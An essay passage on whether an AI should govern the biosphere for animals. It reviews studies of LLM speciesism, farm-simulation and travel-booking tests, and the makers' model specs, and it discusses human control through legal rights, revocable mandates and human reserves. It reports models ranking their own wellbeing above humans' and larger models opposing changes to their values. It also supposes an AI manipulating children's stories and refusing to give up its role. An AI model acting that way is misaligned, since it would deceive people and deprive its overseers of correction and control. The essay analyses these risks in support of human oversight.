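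The team also gave seven models tests that psychologists had used on people. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, where higher means more speciesist, American adults had averaged about 3.6, and the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. But in a hypothetical where two boats were sinking and only one could be rescued, the models nearly always chose to save a single human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, and did so more consistently than adults had.

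A third test, in which a human and a chimpanzee are dying and there is medicine for only one, may explain the contrast. When the two had equal mental abilities, human participants still favoured the human, but every model favoured neither. When the chimpanzee was the more able, five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee. Between two humans, nearly all the models strongly favoured the one with greater mental ability, while people did so only slightly.

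This resembles Kagan's ranking by capacities without the practical rules he adds to protect the people ranked lowest. In the flooded basin, an AI that followed these answers might send its boat to the sheepdog and leave the man with severe brain damage on his roof. However, Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that their descriptions drew attention to mental ability, and a model may give weight to whatever a question mentions. The models' training data probably also included the published questionnaires. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

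### What they do when nobody asks about animals

Many tests grade what a model writes. One of them, ANIMA, has 26 questions about animal welfare, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). Two tests from 2026 give the model a job instead.

In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go round it, which usually took 2 units from a tank of about 200. The instructions said that the drivers' "morality" would count towards their score, without defining it. GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals it met, Claude Sonnet 5 ran over 18%, and the older GPT-4o mini ran over 99%. All nine avoided the rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

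When the researchers then removed the reference to morality, GPT-5.6 Terra ran over every animal it met, and the other five reasoning models in this comparison ran over at least 84%. DeepSeek V3.1 reasoned that there was "no downside to driving over the pig". Even with the reference to morality in place, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 ran over animals from about 3% to 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from about 4% to 39%.

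Every model ran over wild animals more often than farmed ones, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. That would be a problem in an AI that manages the biosphere, since most wild animals have no owner.

The pigs in this experiment were not real, and several models described the task as a game in their reasoning. The instructions told them to act as though the shift were real, but a person might run over a pig in a video game and never do so on a farm. The test is therefore better evidence of how much a few words can change a model's behaviour than of how it would treat a living animal.

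*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models booked outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Someone who wanted an authentic spectacle in Seville, for example, could get a bullfight or a flamenco show. An agent choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models between 19% and 40%. When the instructions described the travel company as caring about "the people, animals, and places" a trip touches, these rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

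The comparison with chance may make the models look worse than they are. The researchers deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to each request, so an agent that did as the customer asked would usually choose it, and nobody has measured how often human travel agents would. The differences between outings are more informative, since the models avoided a marine park in Orlando 1% of the time but a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time. They generally did better where animal welfare made up a larger share of the public discussion of an activity. If they learned their concern for animals from that discussion, they would tend to overlook the same animals that people do.

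Models that were kind to animals in one test were not necessarily kind in the other. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the travel agent test and worst in the tractor test. An AI told only to supply the river basin's farms and town as cheaply as possible might treat the native fish as these models treated the boars, unless its instructions mentioned the fish.

### Does a model have values of its own?

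Some researchers think models have preferences that their instructions don't mention. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Hendrycks and colleagues made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or seeing global poverty fall by 10%. For each model, they then gave every outcome a score, called its utility, so that the model was more likely to choose the outcome with the higher score. The larger the model, the better its scores predicted its choices. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1% of the time.

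To compare different groups of people, the researchers fitted a curve for each group:

U = a × ln(N) + b

Here U is the utility of saving N lives, and a and b are numbers that depend on the group. Suppose a is 1 for both Japanese and American lives, but b is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives. Saving one Japanese life then has the same utility as saving ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. The team found roughly this ratio for GPT-4o. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The researchers can apply the same method to animal species.

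The shape of the curve would also matter if an AI used it to govern. Each doubling of N adds the same utility, so saving 2,000 people instead of 1,000 adds no more than saving two instead of one.

Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed in future, which is relevant to whether people could correct a managing AI. However, they also tended to be more averse to gaining power by coercion.

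Critics doubt that these choices reveal values. The models had to pick one of the two outcomes, even if they had no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings don't replicate when a model may answer that it is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues had noticed that some models kept answering "A" whichever outcome came first, and averaged over both orders to correct for this. They also found that the utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions or added typing errors. But larger changes to the wording made GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities much weaker.

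A model's preferences may also not fit a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. The researchers suggest that a model's choices often mix several consistent rankings, perhaps because it learned from millions of people who disagreed. If so, an AI's decision about a farmer could depend on which ranking happened to prevail at the time. However, the researchers found similar inconsistencies when models compared the populations of American cities, so the cause may sometimes be confusion rather than competing values.

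In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Seven models ranked outcomes such as saving the lives of different animals, and these rankings predicted about 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and other texts after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the favoured one 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance. Urging a model to try hard produced the text judges preferred 77% of the time.

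This is good evidence that the models weren't striving for the outcomes they ranked highly. It is less reassuring about an AI that allocates water, because its job would consist of choices like the ones in the original test, and an AI that works equally hard on every task can still favour one side when it chooses. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than their stated preferences do. The best guide to how an AI would run a river would therefore be its record of running rivers. Even that might not predict what a much more powerful successor would do, since it would have different training and could do things that no earlier system had the chance to try.

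### What their makers tell them

Since a few words can change a model's behaviour so much, the developers' own instructions matter. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, whose current version dates from January 2026. Its long list of things for Claude to weigh includes the welfare of nonhuman beings and people's welfare and autonomy, but it doesn't specify how much each should count. Claude is also meant to respect people's choices, including ones it would not make itself.

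Claude's constitution says that when Claude's aims conflict, it should generally prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight over its other ethical values, because current models may have flawed values without knowing it. The constitution also urges extreme caution about giving AIs high-stakes power that people could not take back. A Claude model that followed it could object to the basin's cattle yards and refuse to help run them, but could not seize the sluice gates to close the yards.

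OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The versions published in 2025 say that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, and they rule out using the models to undermine human autonomy. A model must follow OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the business using it, then those of the user. It must not adopt its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown or enforcing morality. The Model Spec says little about animals in these versions. So neither company is asking for the impartial guardian of all sentient life that Sutskever and Moret describe. Both companies' documents are also hard to reconcile with an AI that governs without appeal.

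Such documents may already affect how models treat animals. On Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 did best of all the models, although its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had done worst. The benchmark's makers credit the constitution's words about animals. That is plausible, given the effect of a single reference to morality in the tractor case, but the two models may differ in other ways too. The makers also worry that a model trained this way obeys an instruction about animals without understanding why their welfare matters. This has an advantage for people who want to stay in charge, because they can rewrite an instruction, but so can anyone else who gets hold of the document.

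### What the public wants

In a November 2026 survey of 1,344 American adults, reported in Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans and 69% supported a ban on creating sentient AI. Sutskever's plan assumes that the AI will be sentient, so most Americans would apparently forbid it.

Sympathy for AI has also declined. The share of respondents who said that sentient AIs should be treated with respect fell from 75% in 2021 to 64% in 2026, and support for standards to protect their welfare fell from 59% to 51%. The margin of error is about 3 points, so the first change is clearly real and the second very probably is. About 17% thought some current systems were sentient, compared with 18% in 2021, so respondents hadn't become more doubtful that AI can feel. Sentience Institute also found growing worry about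 harm from AI, which may explain the loss of sympathy.

Wanting AI to be subservient is close to rejecting a handover, but it is compatible with a river basin council letting an AI operate the sluice gates if the council can take back control. People may also answer differently when the alternative is politicians. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. In Europe, 51% were in favour, including 66% of Spaniards, while 69% of Britons were against. Americans opposed the idea by 60% to 40%, and 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour. Giving an algorithm a few seats in parliament falls far short of giving it final control, and the poll came before ChatGPT, so the results may reflect people's trust in politicians more than their trust in AI.

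These figures can't show whether rule by a benevolent AI would be good or bad. Majorities have often been wrong about who deserves consideration, and the survey measured only human opinion, not the interests of cattle. The figures matter more for legitimacy. If a handover would need people's consent, the 85% figure strongly suggests that Americans would refuse it, and its supporters can't assume that everyone else would agree.

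### Why people put humans first

People might rank humans above animals because they think humans have richer minds, or simply because humans are human. In 2022, Lucius Caviola and other psychologists published six studies, with more than 2,200 participants, designed to separate these reasons. Most participants put humans first even when the animal had equal or greater mental abilities, so species itself was the main reason, although mental ability also counted. Many thought every creature should favour its own species, which is close to Williams's view of loyalty. Others thought humans have greater value, whoever is judging.

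Children give humans less priority over animals than adults do. In two studies published in 2021, Matti Wilks and colleagues asked American adults and children aged five to nine whom they would save from sinking boats. The children often chose to save several dogs over one human, and most chose ten pigs over one human. Almost all the adults chose one human even over 100 dogs or pigs. The researchers concluded that people probably learn from their society to put humans so far ahead.

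Critics of speciesism may see this as evidence of a prejudice that children have yet to absorb. But a view isn't a prejudice just because children learn it from other people, since they also learn that promises matter that way. Young children may also understand less about what a death means to a family, or how much life a person stands to lose. The experiment can help explain where the adults' view comes from, but it can't show whether that view is correct.

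If people do learn to put humans first, an AI managing the biosphere could teach them not to. By choosing the stories children hear, it could produce, within a generation or two, voters who would rescue pigs before humans.

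## Can other life be protected while people govern themselves?

With people in charge, the river basin's farms take 60 units of water and the native fish fail to spawn. An AI whose decisions were final might give the fish their 40 units, but the residents could never again overrule a decision about the river. People could also choose something between these two arrangements. They could set aside land for wild animals and leave them alone there, appoint advocates for rivers and animals, give an AI revocable power over a few named matters, or keep part of the Earth for themselves while an AI manages the rest.

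| Arrangement | Who decides | How people reverse a decision | What other life gains | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign territory for wild animals | People on their own land, nobody on the animals' land | Change the law that sets the border | Freedom from mines, roads and farms | Most young animals still die early |
| Legal rights and advocates | Courts and councils, after hearing the advocate | Appeal, or pass a new law | Protection from particular projects | Governments ignore rulings |
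| Limited mandate for an AI | The AI on named matters, on human terms | Suspend the mandate or let it lapse | Quick and skilled management | Nobody can run the system without the AI |
| Human reserve | People inside it, the AI outside | By ordinary politics inside, not at all outside | The land outside | The AI controls the border |

### Sovereignty for wild animals

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, of Queen's University in Canada, made the case for animal sovereignty in their 2011 book *Zoopolis*. They think people's duties to an animal depend partly on its relationship to human society. Cattle and dogs, which people have brought into their society, should be citizens with rights to health care and protection. Animals that live among people without belonging to their society, such as city pigeons, should have some of these rights. Wild animals should have sovereignty over the places where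 they live. In their view, nobody may harm or kill any of these animals for human benefit.

Two critics objected that lions and gazelles can hardly form a self-governing community. In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that sovereignty is meant to protect a way of life, tied to a territory, against conquest, colonisation and rule by outsiders, and that a community's members don't have to get along to qualify for it. A mine that destroyed the savanna would harm both lions and gazelles, so they share an interest in keeping miners out. Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that sovereignty should belong to whole habitats, such as a watershed or a coral reef.

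This would require people to stop extending roads, buildings and mines into wild territory and to stop polluting it. Their population could grow only if the land they already use could support the increase.

Sovereignty also limits how far people may help wild animals. Some countries have almost 100 times the murder rate of others, yet nobody thinks Japan may take over Honduras to make Hondurans safer. Powerful states would use safety as an excuse for greed. Even a well-meaning takeover would deprive Hondurans of their own way of life, including "the freedom to make mistakes". Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that the same is true of ending predation. To stop falcons from eating songbirds, managers would have to confine the birds separately, which would turn nature into a zoo. Donaldson and Kymlicka would still let a passer-by rescue a single animal, or outsiders stop a plague that threatened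 a whole ecosystem.

Horta argues in *Zoopolis, Interventions and the State of Nature* that Donaldson and Kymlicka's case against intervention wrongly assumes wild animals have good lives. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that many animals of fast-breeding species have little chance of a flourishing, independent life, but say that saving them would destroy the independence of animals that do have that chance. The animals with little chance are the majority of wild animals. The argument against intervention is therefore much stronger for wolves and elephants than for frogs and carp, although frogs too are better off when people don't bulldoze their ponds.

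### Does the argument protect people from an AI?

If a managing AI were in Japan's place and humanity in Honduras's, the AI could point to wars, murders and preventable diseases, and offer to end them. Under Donaldson and Kymlicka's argument, that would not entitle it to take over. The argument fits humans better than any other species, because they raise few young, live in complex societies and can say they object.

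But part of the argument supports intervention by the AI. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite Rawls's principle that no society may recklessly use up its own resources and then lay claim to its neighbours'. They think outsiders may intervene to prevent this, and may even have to, and that most human societies constantly do it to wild animals. An AI that accepted *Zoopolis* could therefore stop people from clearing another forest, but the principle would not entitle it to govern them, for example by telling them what to teach their children.

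Cattle are a harder case because they live in human territory. Donaldson and Kymlicka say that other states should intervene only against massive abuses, such as genocide, and someone who regards cattle as citizens might count crowded yards among them. They also point out that nobody proposes invading India or China over the practices behind an estimated 200 million missing women, because outsiders can rarely change customs so embedded in daily life. An AI might leave the yards to human reformers for the same reason, though a very capable one might find the customs easier to change.

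Many people who want to be independent of AI also support culling deer and poisoning introduced rats. Whether these views are consistent depends on why they think people may manage wildlife. If the reason is that people know better than deer what is good for a forest, then an AI that knows better than people may manage people for the same reason.

People could instead justify controlling the deer as repair, since they killed the wolves and owe the forest a remedy. But a manager whose job is repair should try to make itself unnecessary, for example by bringing the wolves back. An AI might claim to be repairing human affairs, but by the same reasoning it would have to stop managing them once the repair was finished.

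Or they could appeal to the capacity for self-government. People can debate laws and agree to limit their numbers, while deer can't. On this view, someone can accept human care of deer and reject AI rule over people, even if the AI would rule better. This is the most consistent way to hold both views, but it justifies managing deer only for the good of the deer or the forest. It doesn't justify keeping deer plentiful for hunters, as some American states do partly because hunting licences help fund their wildlife agencies.

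### Rivers and forests in court

People can also give other life rights under human law. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature the right to exist, to regenerate and to be restored. Anyone may sue on nature's behalf, even if they have not been harmed themselves. By January 2024 there had been 493 proposals for such rights in 44 countries and other jurisdictions, and about three-quarters of the proposals had succeeded, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Are Rights of Nature Working?*.

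The best-studied success is Los Cedros, an Ecuadorian cloud forest where the government had issued licences to explore for copper and gold. In 2021 the Constitutional Court cancelled the licences and banned mining there. It ruled that the state must halt any activity that plausibly risks extinction or permanent ecological damage, even if the science is uncertain. Researchers from New York University, who visited the forest in 2022 and 2024, found that mining operations had stopped the month after the ruling. The NYU MOTH Program's *Implementing the Rights of Nature* reports that no mining infrastructure remains.

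The government did much less to carry out the court's other orders. The environment ministry failed to implement a management plan with local communities, so most of the work fell to a small scientific station that says it can't protect the forest adequately. The study also measured whether officials and companies obeyed the court, but not how many frogs or monkeys live in the forest. This gap is common, and the Whanganui Chronicle quotes a complaint that ecological outcomes in many such cases are "neither defined nor measured". Even so, Los Cedros is good evidence that a court can stop a particular mine.

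Ecuador's wider record is worse. Cepeda-Hanley's *Pacha Mama vs. the State* describes how a local government largely ignored the country's first ruling of this kind, which protected a river in 2011. In July 2025 President Daniel Noboa dissolved the environment ministry and gave its work to the ministry of energy and mines. In February 2026 legislators voted 77–70 for a law that cuts environmental licensing for mines. Indigenous and environmental groups are challenging it in the Constitutional Court. Also in February, the court released a judgment that nature's rights take effect immediately where harm is continuing, as summarised in Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Ecuador Constitutional Court Case*.

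Ecuador's voters have protected nature more than its government has. Nearly 60% voted in 2023 to end oil drilling in part of Yasuní National Park, and in 2025 more than 60% refused to begin rewriting the constitution. But by May 2026 the government had closed only 10 of the oil field's 247 wells.

Rights seem to work better where local people have a formal role in enforcing them. *Granting legal rights to rivers fails to halt pollution, SEI report warns* (Reissland Lichman, 2026) describes a comparison of two badly polluted rivers. Protection worked relatively well on the Atrato in Colombia, where the government and river communities share legal responsibility. It faltered on the Turag in Bangladesh, where the people who depended on the river lacked the political power to enforce its rights against polluters.

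### An AI that speaks for the fish

An AI could watch a river day and night, which a human guardian can't, and put the fish's case to the basin council whenever the water fell too low. Something like this has begun in Rwanda. According to Brookings' *Interspecies money is here*, a family of mountain gorillas received a digital identity and a wallet in August 2024. A company called Tehanu acted as their trustee, used AI to help identify their interests, and made payments by mobile phone. Tehanu and the Rwandan authorities valued one gorilla at about $3.55 million, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). Tourists pay $1,500 each to visit Rwanda's gorillas, which makes it much easier to raise money for them than for carp.

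A person can also represent nature. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, the National Infrastructure Commission for Wales, a public advisory body, ran a six-month pilot on giving nature a voice in the commission's own governance.

In the basin, a single advocate could not represent the native fish, the carp and the river as a whole, because their interests conflict. The council would have to decide whom to appoint, and that choice could determine the outcome of many later disputes.

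Today's language models are also doubtful representatives, since they absorb human attitudes to animals. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the models' contributions should not yet carry independent weight when people reason together, but supports using them to summarise information, translate, or raise considerations that people have missed. In the basin, an AI could prepare the fish's case, a human guardian could decide whether to argue it, and the council could vote. The guardian would be better prepared, but the council could still decide against the fish.

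### Power on loan

The council could act faster by letting an AI control the sluice gates for five years, with authority over water and nothing else. The mandate should lapse unless the council votes to renew it, because if ending it required a vote, the council might never hold one.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in administrative law, which governs public agencies. Agencies know more about their work than the legislatures that create them or the courts that oversee them, and they may drift from their original goals. American administrative law usually requires agencies to publish a proposed rule, respond to comments and give reasons that a court can review. An AI could produce such reasons in seconds, but Caputo warns that people may not understand its decisions, and review by judges who can't follow the reasons would be a weak check.

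The council could also lose control while still voting on every decision. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that choose which options managers see. If the AI offers the council cuts of 12, 15 or 18 units, the council is unlikely to consider a cut of 8 that the town would pay for. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that people in this position may be blamed for results they had no real power to change. A second adviser with its own river gauges would help if it did not rely on the same AI.

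Dependence is harder to prevent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch off a system but find doing so too disruptive. It recommends independent backup systems, people who keep the necessary skills, and tested transition plans. The US Naval Academy did something similar in 2015 when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly because satellite navigation is open to attack.

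The basin's engineers could run the gates by hand for two weeks a year, including one in August. They would make mistakes, and the fish would suffer some of the harm. If the council ever cancelled the exercise because the damage would be too great, it would know that it could no longer revoke the mandate without unacceptable harm.

Rehearsals won't help with every task, since nobody could practise switching off the management of Pearce's wildlife parks without risking a famine. Mandates therefore suit work that can stop without a disaster. They also suit only AIs that people can stop, because a five-year term wouldn't limit an AI that could refuse to give up its role.

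### A reserve for humans

People who could no longer control an AI might still ask it for a territory of their own. *Sanctuary for Humans* suggests reserving the Earth, or the whole solar system, for humans alone forever, so that people could think about the rest of the universe without fearing for their lives. Such a reserve would not help an AI protect other life on Earth, since all of that life would be inside it.

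A reserve that left room for a steward would have to be smaller. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* cites a passage in the AI 2040 scenario where people divide the world into three kinds of territory by 2036. These include "arcologies", which are tall complexes surrounded by nature, and industrial zones full of robots. Humans are still in charge then, but an AI could later turn the same territories into reserves.

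People in a managed biosphere might largely govern themselves. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that even if a superintelligence ran the world, weaker minds could make decisions that were truly their own, within the resources allotted to them. But the superintelligence would decide how much to allot.

In *Wild Animal Protectorates*, Hooley (2022) proposes a similar position for wild animals, modelled on states under another state's protection. Hooley objects that talk of animal sovereignty obscures how much human states must do to stop their own citizens from harming wild animals. Deer can't keep poachers out, so people have to guard the border against other people. Humans living beside a much stronger AI would have the same problem, because only the AI could stop itself from crossing their border.

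Such promises have often failed. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors then found gold there, and Congress took the hills in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. They could at least appeal to a court, though the award took a century and did not return the hills.

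Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons would share one constitution or live as two peoples under something like international law. Two peoples would need somebody to enforce their agreement. Several AIs with different aims might enforce it, if each had a reason to stop the others from seizing human land. But they might also agree to divide that land among themselves, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did with Poland in the eighteenth century.

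The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, already live in something like a reserve. They drive visitors away, and India forbids boats to come within five nautical miles. After islanders killed an American missionary in 2018, the police arrested none of them. India could land whenever it chose, so by Pettit's standard it dominates the islanders, although they may not know that India exists. Yet they live by their own rules, and it is hard to believe they would be freer under a kind Indian governor.

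A reserve held by permission is therefore worth having, even if it falls short of full freedom. But North Sentinel is small, and India has little use for it. A human reserve with enough farmland for billions of people would take up land that a steward of all life might want for other species.

### The animals' objection

A human reserve would also contain cattle yards. An advocate for animals could make a similar complaint about all these arrangements, because they let the people doing the harm refuse to stop. Few people now think that slave owners should have had a veto over abolition. In 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to phase out factory farming over 25 years. If human control delayed the end of factory farming by thirty years, well over a trillion farmed animals might die in the meantime.

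The comparison with slavery also suggests that self-government doesn't have to let farmers, or even a majority, treat animals as they like. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833 against the wishes of many owners, and the reform didn't require replacing Parliament. In 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled, in a case about a monkey called Estrellita, that individual animals have rights. In 2018 about 63% of Californian voters backed a ban on selling eggs from caged hens. But enslaved people put pressure on Parliament by rebelling and testifying. Hens can't do this, so reform for animals may be much slower.

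The best argument for letting people keep a veto over the AI is that taking it away would not give it to the animals. Hens could not correct an AI that ignored them or misjudged what they feel, but people with a veto could stop it on their behalf. This argument would fail if people could be certain that the AI was right about animals and always would be, because the veto would then only prolong the animals' suffering. Nobody knows how to be certain of that, so people have good reason to keep the veto, even though most of the resulting harm would fall on animals.
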